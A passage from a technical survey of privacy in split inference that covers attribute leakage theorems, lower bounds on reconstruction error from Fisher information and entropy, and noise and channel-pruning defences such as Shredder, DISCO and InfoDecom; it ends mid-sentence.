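This version uses base 2, where most researchers use $e$, so that $\varepsilon$ is in bits. Seeing the output can shift the odds between any two photos by at most a factor of $2^\varepsilon$. Because one photo may show a smile and the other may not, a small $\varepsilon$ hides whether the photo shows a smile, along with everything else in it.

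Stadler and colleagues show that LDP with parameter $\varepsilon$ implies the least-privilege principle with $\gamma = \varepsilon$. Under LDP, each $\max_x P(z|x)$ in the formula for maximal leakage is at most $2^\varepsilon P(z|x')$, where $x'$ is one fixed photo. The probabilities $P(z|x')$ add up to 1 over all $z$, so the leakage is at most $\varepsilon$.

They conclude that least-privilege features can't preserve more accuracy than differential privacy, as earlier researchers had hoped. The theorem does set the same ceiling on accuracy for both, but LDP can fall far short of it. LDP implies the least-privilege principle at the same numerical setting, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a device that works out the answer itself and flips it 10% of the time has a maximal leakage of 0.85 bits, so it satisfies the least-privilege principle with $\gamma = 0.85$. Under LDP, the ratio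 $0.9/0.1 = 9$ makes $\varepsilon$ 3.17 bits. To bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.85, the device would have to flip 36% of its answers. At the same setting, LDP therefore allows 64% accuracy and the least-privilege principle allows 90%. LDP gives stronger protection in return, since it limits what each output can reveal, whereas maximal leakage is an average over outputs.

Zhao and colleagues observed the trade-off in practice when they compared nine training and privacy methods on census records and face photos. Local differential privacy (LDP) with Laplace noise was among the methods that hid the chosen secrets well, but it could lose much more task accuracy than methods designed to hide one attribute.

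### What the leaking attribute can be

Suppose half the photos show a smile and the app is right 90% of the time for each label. Its utility is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. By the theorem, an attacker can guess some attribute correctly at least 1.8 times as often with the features and the label as with the label alone.

This leak needn't be about the face. If the phone runs the whole network and sends only the one-bit prediction, the theorem still applies, and we can construct an attribute with ten values that leaks. The attribute takes the value 10 when the prediction is wrong, and one of the values 1 to 9 at random when it is right. The prediction is wrong 10% of the time, so each value has a probability of 10%, and someone who knows only the true label can't guess the attribute correctly more than 10% of the time.

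Someone who also sees the prediction can tell whether it was wrong. If it was, which happens 10% of the time, the attribute must be 10. If it was right, a guess among the other nine values succeeds one time in nine, which adds $0.9 \times 1/9$, or another 10%. The chance of guessing the attribute correctly therefore doubles to 20%, a gain of 1 bit, which is more than the 0.85 bits that the theorem requires.

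The attacker has learned only whether the app made a mistake. That one bit can only sort photos into two groups, so no method can rebuild a face from it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an attacker can reconstruct the input, which is a separate question with its own bounds. The leak also wouldn't help an operator who sees the prediction but doesn't know the true label, because each of the ten values would still have a probability of 10% for that operator.

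The attribute has to depend on the true label as well as the photo. Suppose it is a property of the photo alone, such as whether the person wears glasses, and that the true label agrees with the prediction 90% of the time for every photo. Someone who has only the true label can then use it in place of the prediction when guessing the attribute. The prediction can therefore raise the best chance of guessing correctly by a factor of at most $1/0.9$, or 0.15 bits. That is well below the utility of 0.85 bits, so the theorem would be false if it covered only properties of the photo.

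### How much depends on uncertain labels

The assumption is plausible for many tasks. People disagree about whether a face is smiling, and annotators mislabel even clear cases. But the leakage that the theorem guarantees doesn't shrink as the uncertainty gets smaller. If the prediction is wrong only once in a million photos, the same construction works with a million values instead of ten. The attacker's chance goes from one in a million to two in a million, which is still a gain of 1 bit.

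The reason is that the measure is a ratio. Issa and colleagues defend ratios because secrets such as passwords are hard to guess, so an attacker's gain in percentage points can look trivial even when the leak is serious. That is reasonable for passwords, but doubling a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the artificial attribute here harms nobody.

The conflict disappears if the label is a fixed function of the input, because the device can send the label itself, which adds nothing to the fundamental leakage, so $\gamma$ is 0. Stadler and colleagues prove this, and also that under their assumption only features completely independent of the photo reach 0. For the most accurate possible classifier, $\gamma$ can therefore rise from 0 to 1 bit because one photo in a million is mislabelled.

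Many developers only want the split app to give the same answer as the original network did on one machine. If they treat that answer as the correct label, it is a fixed function of the photo, so the exception applies. However, to use the exception, the phone would have to compute the answer itself by running the whole network, which splitting was meant to avoid. A phone that runs only two layers has to send much more than the answer, and what it sends can leak information about the photo even when the photo fully determines the label.

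### Leakage of ordinary attributes

The attribute that is guaranteed to leak may be artificial, so only experiments can show whether ordinary attributes leak. Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photos labeled yes or no for many attributes. They picked 12 largely subjective attributes, so that their assumption would probably hold, and trained a small convolutional network to predict each one. For each task, they compared two attackers trying to guess each of the other attributes. One used only the correct task label. The other also had the features from the network's last layer and used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained the attackers on a fifth of the photos and averaged each result over five repetitions.

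For every task, the features improved the attacker's guess of at least one other attribute by a larger factor than they improved the prediction of the task itself. The smile network's features helped the attacker guess whether the person was white, and the features of a network trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

Stadler and colleagues then trained the network to hide the attribute that had leaked most for each task. They used gradient reversal, in which the encoder learns to make a second classifier fail at predicting the attribute. Leakage of the hidden attribute fell, but leakage of another rose, and every task again had an attribute whose gain exceeded the utility. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. It is consistent with the results on a single secret, because hiding the chosen attribute did work. But a developer who reports success on one attribute may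 have made another easier to infer.

These experiments go beyond the theorem in one respect, since they found leaks about real people's attributes without having to construct an attribute. But an attacker's gain can exceed the utility and still be modest in absolute terms. If 80% of the photos have the same task label, always guessing that label is right 80% of the time, so even a perfect network has a utility of only $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 bits. An attacker can exceed that by raising the accuracy of a guess from 50% to 63%.

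The pattern also appeared with ResNet-18 and with a tabular-data network trained on Texas hospital records. Features from earlier layers of the small network leaked slightly more than those from the last layer, but the difference wasn't significant. On census records, with a different method of hiding attributes, the gain exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes tested.

### Learning from encoded data

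*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves impossibility results for a related plan. For example, a hospital publishes encoded versions of its patients' scans, and anyone can then train an ordinary model on them. The plan works if the model is accurate and the encoded scans hide the originals.

In their strict test of hiding, the attacker chooses two inputs with the same label, receives the encoding of one, and has to say which it was. If the same encoding supports many unrelated tasks, the attacker can almost always do this once the models' error on encoded data is low enough. The attacker trains one classifier per task on encoded examples and runs them all on the encoding. For face photos, this would give a list such as "glasses, no beard, smiling, over 40". Two people rarely share a long list, so comparing it with the two candidates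 usually shows which one was encoded.

With only one task, for any margin $\tau$ and a model with error rate $\epsilon$ on encoded data, either the attacker identifies the input with probability at least $1 - \epsilon - \tau$, or there is an efficient way to learn the task with accuracy at least $1 - \tau$. For example, if the error rate is 10% and the margin is 5%, either the attacker is right at least 85% of the time or someone can efficiently obtain a classifier that is at least 95% accurate. If the task is too hard to learn efficiently to that accuracy, the encoding isn't private in this sense. An encoder that sends only the correct label is again private and loses no accuracy, but whoever builds it must already have a perfect classifier.

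These theorems concern training, and only part of them carries over to a user who sends features to a finished model. The argument from many tasks carries over best, because it only needs features from which an attacker can learn many different things. A general-purpose encoder produces such features, since they have to serve many applications. If an encoder is built for one task, its developers have already trained a classifier, so the difficulty of learning the task is no longer an obstacle, and the phone could in principle send only the prediction. Even the prediction fails the strict test if the app makes mistakes, because the attacker can choose two smiling photos, one that the app classifies correctly and one that it gets wrong, and use the prediction to tell them apart.

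Telling two candidate photos apart is also much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. Carlini and colleagues say that their theorems don't rule out an encoding that prevents reconstruction. But they did reconstruct images from InstaHide, a scheme that blends several images and randomly flips the signs of the pixels. Its designers had published 5,000 encoded images made from 100 originals as a challenge. The attack found the encodings that came from the same original and combined them to recover nearly identical copies. A server could similarly combine encodings if a phone sent it the same photo many times with fresh noise each time.

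## Lower bounds on an attacker's reconstruction error

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, point out that researchers have broken several encoding schemes that once seemed private. A lower bound on reconstruction error applies to every method of reconstructing the input from the features, including methods nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The bound depends on assumptions about the encoder, the noise and the inputs.

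The lowest reconstruction error any attacker could achieve lies between the lower bound and the error of the best attack tried so far. If these two values are far apart, the attack is weak or the bound is loose.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the input shows up in the features, compared with the noise. Suppose one pixel of a photo gets slightly brighter. If the features shift by much more than the noise, the server can detect the change, and the Fisher information about that pixel is high. For an encoder that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, it is

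$$F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} J(x)^\top J(x).$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel. $F(x)$ is a square table with one row and one column per pixel, and its trace, $\operatorname{Tr} F(x)$, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Halving the noise quadruples every entry of $F(x)$. The formula requires noise and a smooth encoder, so Maeng and colleagues add noise and replace any functions that have kinks or jumps in their slope.

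In a small example, the input is two independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder multiplies $x_1$ by 1 and $x_2$ by 0.1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each result. The Fisher information is $1^2/0.1^2 = 100$ for $x_1$ and $0.1^2/0.1^2 = 1$ for $x_2$.

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, first applied this measure to split inference. They showed that, for an input with $d$ values, an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least $d/\operatorname{Tr} F(x)$. An attacker is unbiased if its reconstructions of any given input, averaged over the noise, equal that input. The bound doesn't cover biased attackers, and real attackers are usually biased because they use what they know about photos. For example, an attacker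 that always guesses the average photo has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the photos, even if $d/\operatorname{Tr} F(x)$ is a hundred times larger.

The 2023 paper extends the bound to all attackers by adding a term for what they know beforehand. For an input with probability density $p(x)$, the prior matrix is

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(x)\, \nabla \log p(x)^\top\right].$$

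It measures how sharply the probability changes from one input to a slightly different one. For a bell curve with variance $v$, it is $1/v$, so a narrow distribution, which makes guessing easy, has a large prior term. The bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{d}\right] \ge \frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Tr} F(x)] + \operatorname{Tr} Q}.$$

In the example, the Fisher terms add up to 101 and the prior terms to 2, so any attacker's error is at least $2/103$, or about 0.019.

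Maeng and colleagues tested their new bound on artificial data for which they knew the prior exactly, with each input made of 784 values drawn from a normal distribution. The error of an unbiased attack matched the 2022 bound, but the error of an attack that used the prior fell below it. Neither attack's error fell below the new bound.

### The accuracy that remains

The 2023 paper expresses privacy as 1/dFIL, where dFIL (diagonal Fisher information leakage) is $\operatorname{Tr} F(x)/d$. This is the guaranteed error against an unbiased attacker. To reach a chosen value, the phone sets the noise to

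$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(J^\top J)}{d \times \text{dFIL}}}.$$

*InfoDecom* (2025), a later defence, uses this rule for one of its baselines. The rule treats $\sigma$ as a constant. If the phone recalculates $\sigma$ for each photo, the noise level reveals a little about the photo, which the formula for $F(x)$ does not account for.

Noise alone ruined most of the models, so Maeng and colleagues also trained the network with a similar amount of noise, squeezed the features through a layer with few channels, and added a training penalty that favours features needing little noise relative to their size. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network scored 92.70%.

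| Cut | 1/dFIL | Noise only | With the three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 10 | 10.70% | 74.44% |
| After the first layer | 100 | 10.14% | 57.97% |
| After block 4 | 10 | 22.11% | 91.35% |
| After block 4 | 100 | 12.94% | 84.27% |
| After block 6 | 10 | 78.48% | 92.35% |
| After block 6 | 100 | 33.54% | 87.58% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. With a cut after block 4 and 1/dFIL at 10, the three measures reduce the accuracy loss from 70 points to just over one. Training with noise seems to matter most for early cuts. The 2022 system, which used only the compression layer and the penalty, scored 13.57% with the earliest cut at the same 1/dFIL. But on DistilBert, a small language model used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the measures lowered accuracy from 90.25% to 83.03% with the latest cut and 1/dFIL at 10.

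When developers scale pixel values to a variance of 1, as is common, an attacker who answers with the average image already gets an error of about 1, so no bound for all attackers can be higher. A 1/dFIL of 10 therefore doesn't guarantee an error of 10 against a realistic attacker. It means that the features add 0.1 per pixel to the denominator of the bound, while the prior adds at least 1, so seeing the features lowers the bound by at most 9%. This percentage describes the setting better than the number 10 does, although the bound may be far below the true error.

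### Counting each direction separately

In the two-number example, the best possible attacker has an average error of about 0.255, far above the older bound of 0.019. Its mean squared error is $1/101$ for $x_1$ and $1/2$ for $x_2$. The older bound is too low because it adds up the information about both numbers before dividing, so the 100 units about $x_1$ lower the bound as if knowing $x_1$ precisely also helped with $x_2$.

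Hwang and colleagues fix this by inverting the whole matrix and then taking the trace:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{d}\right] \ge \frac{1}{d}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\left(\mathbb{E}[F(x)] + Q\right)^{-1}\right).$$

For the example, this gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{100+1} + \frac{1}{1+1}\right) \approx 0.255,$$

which is exactly the error of the best attacker. For photos, the terms belong to directions rather than single pixels. A direction is a pattern of changes across many pixels, such as making the left half of the photo brighter and the right half darker. The new bound is never below the old one, and the two are equal only if the attacker ends up equally well informed about every direction. An encoder that spread the same 101 units of information evenly over both numbers would have a bound of 0.019 by either method.

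Suppose the app only needs to know whether $x_1$ is positive. If the server reads the answer from the sign of the first feature, it is right 96.8% of the time, so the features remain useful even though the attacker can't reconstruct the input as a whole. But if the app needed the sign of $x_2$ instead, the server would be right only 75% of the time. To raise that to 96.8%, the phone would have to cut the noise to a tenth, and the bound would fall from 0.255 to 0.005. A defence can preserve both utility and privacy only to the extent that the task and the rest of the photo depend on different directions.

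### Encoders that add no noise

Many proposed encoders are deterministic. Without noise, the Fisher information is infinite in every direction that affects the features, and the older bound falls to zero. Hwang and colleagues give a version that counts only the directions the encoder ignores for every input. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that together span everything ignored, then

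$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{d}\right] \ge \frac{1}{d}\operatorname{Tr}\left((U^\top Q\, U)^{-1}\right).$$

If the encoder in the example dropped $x_2$ and sent $x_1$ exactly, the bound would be 0.5, because the attacker would have no error on $x_1$ and could only guess $x_2$. The bound is highest when the encoder discards directions that are hard to guess from general knowledge of photos.

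The bound may be zero for the smile app. Its encoder sends 147,456 numbers for a photo of 6,912, so there may be no direction in which the photo can change without changing the features. Even an encoder with a small output can have a bound of zero if the directions that leave its output unchanged vary from photo to photo.

Finding the ignored directions is also difficult. The researchers estimate the encoder's average sensitivity from 256 images, so the estimate for an ignored direction can be slightly above zero. They therefore treat a direction as ignored if its squared sensitivity is below some fraction of the largest. With a fraction of one in 10,000, the bounds held in their tests, but with one in 100, attacks achieved a lower error than the bound. With a threshold of zero, the bound always held but was very loose.

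The two-number example shows how a threshold can give the wrong error. Without noise, an attacker recovers both numbers exactly, since dividing the second feature by 0.1 gives $x_2$. The squared sensitivities are 1 and 0.01, so a threshold of 2% would count $x_2$ as discarded and imply an error of 0.5. The theorem is sound, but the result is an estimate when the threshold is chosen by experiment.

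### Bounding LPIPS

Hwang and colleagues also derive a bound for LPIPS and other measures that compare images by the distance between their hidden features in some network. Let $\Psi(x)$ be those hidden features and $J_\Psi$ their Jacobian, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the directions the phone's encoder ignores. Without noise, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Psi(\hat{x}) - \Psi(x)\|^2 \ge \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\|J_\Psi P\|_F^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|t\|^2}.$$

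The numerator measures how sensitive LPIPS is to the ignored directions. The vector $t$ in the denominator combines the prior in those directions with the curvature of $\Psi$. The bound is high if the encoder discards fine texture and LPIPS is sensitive to texture. If the encoder keeps everything LPIPS is sensitive to, the bound is close to zero and only noise can raise it.

### How the spectrum-aware bounds did in tests

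Hwang and colleagues tested their bounds on random Gaussian inputs, on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10. The encoders were single linear layers of various output sizes and the early layers of image networks, some with random weights and some trained. One attack searched for a matching image, using a diffusion model to favor likely images, and the other was a trained decoder.

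On Gaussian inputs with linear encoders, the best possible attack's error equaled the MSE bound. On the real images, no attack's error fell below the MSE bound in the main tests. The bound was fairly tight for linear encoders and early cuts, and looser for deeper, trained encoders. Either the bound misses part of what makes deep features hard to invert or the attacks on those features were too weak, and it is unclear from these experiments which is true. Each attack result on the real images averages only 16 images, so these tests are more likely to reveal a large error in the bound than a small one. The LPIPS bounds also held, but they were almost flat once the encoder's output was smaller than the image, so they are of little use for judging which of two compressing encoders is safer.

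Hwang and colleagues suggest dividing the MSE bound for an attacker who sees no features by the bound for one who sees them, then taking the natural logarithm. A score of zero means that the features don't lower the bound. In the two-number example, the score is $\ln(1/0.255)$, or about 1.37. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from encoders that scored below 0.01 showed little of the original, but on MNIST some digits were still recognisable at 0.005.

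They traced the difference to the label. The average of all MNIST images of a 7 looks a lot like any particular 7, so an attacker who knows only the digit can already produce a good reconstruction. This is fundamental leakage, which no encoder that allows accurate classification can remove. In CIFAR-10, the average of all cat photos doesn't resemble any one cat. The average smiling face probably doesn't identify anyone either, so this problem should be much smaller for the smile app.

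### The conditional-entropy bound

Xia and colleagues start from uncertainty instead of sensitivity. The conditional entropy $H(x|z)$ measures how uncertain the input remains after the attacker has seen the features $z$. With entropy in nats, they prove that the mean squared error of any attacker is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\pi e} \exp\left(\frac{2H(x|z)}{d}\right).$$

The best reconstruction is the average of all the inputs that could have produced the features, weighted by their probability. Its error is the spread of those inputs around that average. Among all distributions with a given spread, a bell curve has the highest entropy. The spread of the inputs must therefore be at least that of a bell curve with the same entropy. This gives a lower bound on the error, which rises with the entropy.

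In the two-number example, the entropy bound is 0.070, between the other two. All three bounds are averages of the attacker's errors on the two numbers, $1/101$ and $1/2$. The older Fisher bound is their harmonic mean, the entropy bound their geometric mean and the spectrum-aware bound their ordinary mean. The first two are lower because the small error on the number that the attacker knows well affects them more.

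Nobody can calculate $H(x|z)$ directly for photos. Xia and colleagues assume that the encoder first computes noise-free features $\hat{z}$ and then adds Gaussian noise, and write

$$H(x|z) = H(x) - I(z;\hat{z}).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the photo before the attacker sees anything. The second is the information that gets through the noise. To limit it, they group the features into $k$ clusters and model each as a bell curve. If cluster $i$ holds a share $\pi_i$ of the inputs and has covariance $\Sigma_i$, and the noise has covariance $\Sigma_p$, then

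$$I(z;\hat{z}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i \ln\frac{1}{\pi_i} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\left[\ln\det(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_i) - \ln\det \Sigma_p\right].$$

The determinant, $\det$, grows with the volume over which values spread. The first sum is the information about which cluster the photo belongs to. The second sum grows as the spread within a cluster increases relative to the noise. Tight clusters therefore reveal little about the photo beyond its cluster, which is close to its label if the classifier is well trained. The formula varies smoothly with the encoder's weights, so developers can use it as a training penalty.

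The right-hand side is still an upper limit if the clusters are not bell curves, as long as the shares and covariances are correct, because a bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same spread. The bound also requires $H(x)$, the entropy of photos in general. Xia and colleagues call it intractable and use a chosen value instead, which is why they describe the result as relative.

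A placeholder value is enough to compare encoders on the same kind of photo, because it shifts every estimate equally, but it can't guarantee a minimum error. If it is too high by 1 nat per pixel value, the formula overstates the bound by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. In a test on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of noise, a trained decoder's error rose roughly exponentially with the estimated entropy, as the theorem suggests. This result supports using the estimate to rank encoders, but it doesn't show that the estimate is a valid minimum error.

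Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, calculate an entropy from the Fisher information matrix to avoid needing the entropy of photos. However, their measure, as calculated, covers only unbiased attackers. If the encoder ignores any direction in the input, the measure implies an infinite error, although an attacker who always guesses the average photo has a finite one.

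A certificate would need a value for $H(x)$ that is very unlikely to be too high. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) provide one for a different problem, the reconstruction of training records from a model trained with differential privacy. They add a little artificial noise to the data within the analysis, because the kind of entropy they need isn't defined for pixels with a finite number of values. They then estimate the entropy from a sample of photos and subtract margins for sampling error, so the result is below the true value with 95% confidence. On celebrity faces, they guaranteed that an attacker's root-mean-square error was at least 51% of the error of the best guess made without the model. The model's accuracy was 96.1%, one point lower than without privacy protection.

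Their theorem works with any valid limit on the leaked information, so a limit for split features could in principle replace the one for training. But training with noise hides one record among thousands, while a phone's features describe a single photo and probably reveal far more about it. The guaranteed minimum error might then be close to zero.

### Where the guarantees weaken

All the bounds for arbitrary attackers are averages over inputs, because for any single photo there is an attacker who always outputs exactly that photo. A user with an unusually exposed photo may therefore have much less protection than the bound suggests. Maeng and colleagues propose that the device calculate dFIL for each input and handle leaky ones separately. This would identify photos to which the features are unusually sensitive, but the bound still wouldn't be a guarantee for each user.

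The bounds are also averages over directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a 1/dFIL of 10 allows a total Fisher information of about 307. If this is spread evenly, it reveals almost nothing about any one direction. But an encoder could concentrate it on three directions, about 100 units each, and an attacker would then know those three as precisely as $x_1$ in the example. If they carried the broad layout of the image, the reconstruction might be recognisable despite a high average error.

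The prior term is harder to handle. Natural photos occupy such a thin slice of all possible images that their density changes abruptly, so the term isn't properly defined. Both Fisher bounds therefore apply to photos smoothed by adding Gaussian noise. Maeng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, for pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who recovered the clean photo perfectly would still have an error of 0.0625 against the smoothed version, so a guaranteed error of up to 0.0625 does not rule out perfect reconstruction of the clean photo. When they reduced the standard deviation to 0.01, an attack achieved an error below their estimated bound. Hwang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1, for which a perfect reconstruction of the clean photo has an error of 0.01 against the smoothed version.

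Even for smoothed photos, the researchers have to estimate the prior with a trained model. If that estimate understates what attackers know, the bound is too high. Hwang and colleagues ran a consistency check that a correct prior must pass in every direction. Their estimate, from a public diffusion model, failed in some directions, though less often and less badly than the 2023 paper's method. The bounds for photos are therefore well-founded estimates rather than theorems, which require a known prior, as with artificial data.

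Sending the same input repeatedly with fresh noise also weakens the guarantee, because the Fisher information adds up across transmissions. After 100 transmissions of the same two numbers, the bound in the example falls from 0.255 to 0.005. A video call or a burst of near-identical photos could have a similar effect, so a bound for one photo should come with a limit on how often the phone sends it.

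A lower bound also can't show which of two defences is safer, because it may be close to the true error for one and far below it for the other. In the 2022 experiments, when the network was cut at the latest layer tested, the attack failed to reconstruct any image, whatever the value of dFIL.

### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

These results are consistent with the theorem that useful features must reveal some attribute beyond the label, because a reconstruction bound concerns the input as a whole. In the two-number example, the label shows whether $x_1$ is positive. The features also reveal whether it is above 1, which the label doesn't determine, but the attacker's average error is still 0.255.

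The same features fail Carlini and colleagues' strict test, which requires that an attacker be unable to tell apart two inputs with the same label. If $x_1$ is 0.5 in one input and 1.5 in the other, the features differ by ten standard deviations of the noise, and the attacker guesses wrong less than one time in a million, even without knowing $x_2$. Hwang and colleagues give that negative result as their reason for pursuing the weaker goal of preventing reconstruction.

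Guaranteeing a minimum reconstruction error is a weaker goal than differential privacy, and it reduces accuracy much less. Maeng and colleagues compared their noise, which is based on Fisher information, with a form of differential privacy, setting both to guarantee the same minimum error of 0.01 against unbiased attackers. ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 87.52% with their noise and 33% with differential privacy. The comparison favours their method because it measures differential privacy only by the reconstruction error it implies and ignores its ability to hide smaller differences. Those differences may matter more than the reconstruction to a user who mainly worries that the server will learn one fact, such as an illness visible in a scan.

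## Experiments with noise and deletion on image models

Adding noise to a trained network's features, or deleting some of them at random, damages features regardless of whether the server model relies on them. Much of the later research tries to make the damage more selective.

### Random noise and random deletion

With additive noise, the phone sends $z + \delta$ instead of $z$, where each entry of $\delta$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The strength of the noise is determined by $\sigma$. Laplacian noise has more values near zero and more extreme ones than Gaussian noise. With dropout, the phone sets each feature to zero with a fixed probability, and that probability determines the strength.

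In the smile app, noise and deletion both distort the features around the mouth as much as those around the hairline. The server model becomes less accurate because it was not trained on features distorted in this way. An attacker may be less affected, since the app sends about 21 features for every pixel value. If these were independent noisy copies of that value, averaging them would cut the noise to about a fifth. A decoder trained on noisy features can learn to do something similar. The server model can too, but only if its developers retrain it.

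In experiments first released in 2021, Dong and colleagues tested these defences on ResNet-50, with the first 35 layers on the device. Their attacker had the encoder's weights but no real photos. It generated 10,000 synthetic images whose features matched the averages and variances recorded inside the network during training. It then trained an inverse for each block of layers on these images and chained the inverses together.

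Every defence lowered both the network's accuracy and the quality of the reconstructions. The level of noise mattered more than its type, probably because the server model and the attacker both combine many features, and the sum of many independent random numbers is close to a bell curve whichever type of noise is used. Laplacian noise at a level of 0.2 lowered accuracy by about 20%, but the reconstructed images were still clearly recognisable. Dropout reduced accuracy less and also protected less. The paper plots each defence against its own strength setting, so these plots don't show which defence leaks less at equal accuracy.

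The noise levels in that study are now mainly of historical interest. Attackers have since gained access to generative models, so a level that stopped the 2021 attack might not stop a current one.

In *DISCO*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020) increased Gaussian noise until their attack could no longer reconstruct face photos. At that noise level, $\sigma = 400$, the network did little better than guessing. This $\sigma$ can't be compared with the 0.2 above, because the effect of noise depends on the size of the features it is added to.

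### Noise with a learned pattern

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, leave the network's weights alone and learn the noise instead. Their method starts with one random number $n_i$ for each feature. It adds these numbers to the features of training images, runs the server model, and adjusts the numbers to lower

$$-\sum_{c} y_c \log p_c \;-\; \alpha \sum_i |n_i|.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The second term rewards large noise, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The noise therefore grows most where it least affects the server model's predictions. In the smile app, the noise might become large in the corners of the photo and stay small around the mouth. Raising $\alpha$ adds more noise to features the task needs, which lowers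 accuracy.

Once accuracy is acceptable, the method fits a Laplace distribution to the learned noise values. It saves the distribution's two parameters and the order of the features from most to least noise. It repeats the training until it has 20 such records. For each photo, the phone picks one record at random, draws new noise values from its distribution and assigns them to the features in the saved order.

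Mireshghallah and colleagues tested five image networks and one that sorts news articles by topic. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.58%, and the estimated mutual information between input and features fell by between 62% and 94%. (The paper gives the average reduction as 74.70%, but its six figures average about 72%.) The first reductions in mutual information lowered accuracy only slightly, since much of the information was irrelevant to the task. Beyond a certain point, accuracy dropped quickly.

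The researchers didn't test reconstruction, and mutual information is weak evidence about it. For the network that classified celebrity faces by gender, the estimated mutual information fell from 28,732 bits to 7,269, but fewer than 5 bits are enough to tell apart the 24 people in the photos. The estimates are also uncertain, because calculating mutual information for inputs this large is "a long-standing open problem", according to Deng and colleagues.

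The phone also adds almost the same noise each time it uses a given record. If 10,000 numbers come from the same distribution, the largest, the second largest and so on hardly change from one draw to the next. Each record fixes the order in which the phone assigns these numbers to features, so the noise on a typical feature varies by around 1% between uses. The phone is in effect adding one of 20 nearly fixed patterns. An attacker who extracted the records from the app could subtract each pattern in turn and keep the most plausible result.

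If the developers know which attribute to hide, they can add a third term that favors noise that makes a classifier of that attribute fail. On the celebrity faces, this made people harder to identify than the general version did, but it removed less information overall.

### Removing selected channels

Deleting some channels may not prevent inversion, because the features are redundant. A channel is the grid of numbers that one filter produces, and different channels often show much the same picture. When they do, an attacker can recover a whole face from the channels that remain.

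DISCO, the defence that Singh and colleagues propose, starts by reducing this overlap. The phone cuts the photo into 64 tiles, enlarges each to full size and passes it through a convolutional layer, then averages the results to give one grid per tile. The encoder receives these 64 grids, each showing a different part of the photo. Deleting a channel of the encoder's output is then more likely to remove something that the other channels don't show.

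For each photo, a small extra network scores the channels of the encoder's output and sets some of them to zero. The pruning ratio $R$ is the share it removes. During training, a simulated attacker tries to reconstruct the photo or predict a private attribute. The scoring network learns to delete the channels that help this attacker and keep those that help the server model, while the encoder is trained only on the task. Accuracy falls when the same channel helps both the attacker and the server model. Developers can change $R$ after release if they trained the server model with several values.

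On face photos, DISCO lowered the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.88 to 0.38 and task accuracy from 97.35% to 95.66%. Those reconstructions came from a search that used the encoder's weights. Singh and colleagues also trained a decoder, which did much better than the search against DISCO but worse against the other methods they tested. DISCO's SSIM of 0.38 therefore comes from the attack that was weaker against it, while the other methods' scores come from the attack that was stronger against them. Singh and colleagues judged that the decoder's faces did not reveal the person's identity.

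DISCO protected the secret less well when it depended on the same part of the face as the task. When the task was smile detection, DISCO reduced the attacker's accuracy in predicting whether the person had a big nose from 61.6% to 55.9%. Accuracy in predicting whether the mouth was open fell only from 81.4% to 78.3%. Smiles and open mouths tend to occur together and in the same place, so probably few channels revealed one without the other.

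### Deleting first, then adding noise

*InfoDecom*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines both approaches. It argues that earlier defences lose so much accuracy because they add noise to hide information the task doesn't need. If the phone removes that information first, less noise should give the same protection. The defence has three steps.

The phone divides the photo into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. The first coefficient is the block's average brightness, the next few describe gradual changes across it, and the last ones describe fine texture. The phone deletes the coefficients that tend to be largest, which are the low-frequency ones, and gives the rest to the encoder (54 of the 64 by default). People rely mainly on the low frequencies to see what an image shows, but a network can often classify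 it from the high ones.

The second step takes place in training. Developers train the encoder to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|z_i - z_j\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $z_j$ is the features of another image, chosen at random. The second term pulls the features of different images together, which makes them harder to tell apart, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is too high, images with different labels also become hard to tell apart. Simply making all the features smaller would satisfy this term without improving privacy, because the third step would shrink the noise in proportion.

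In that step, the phone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

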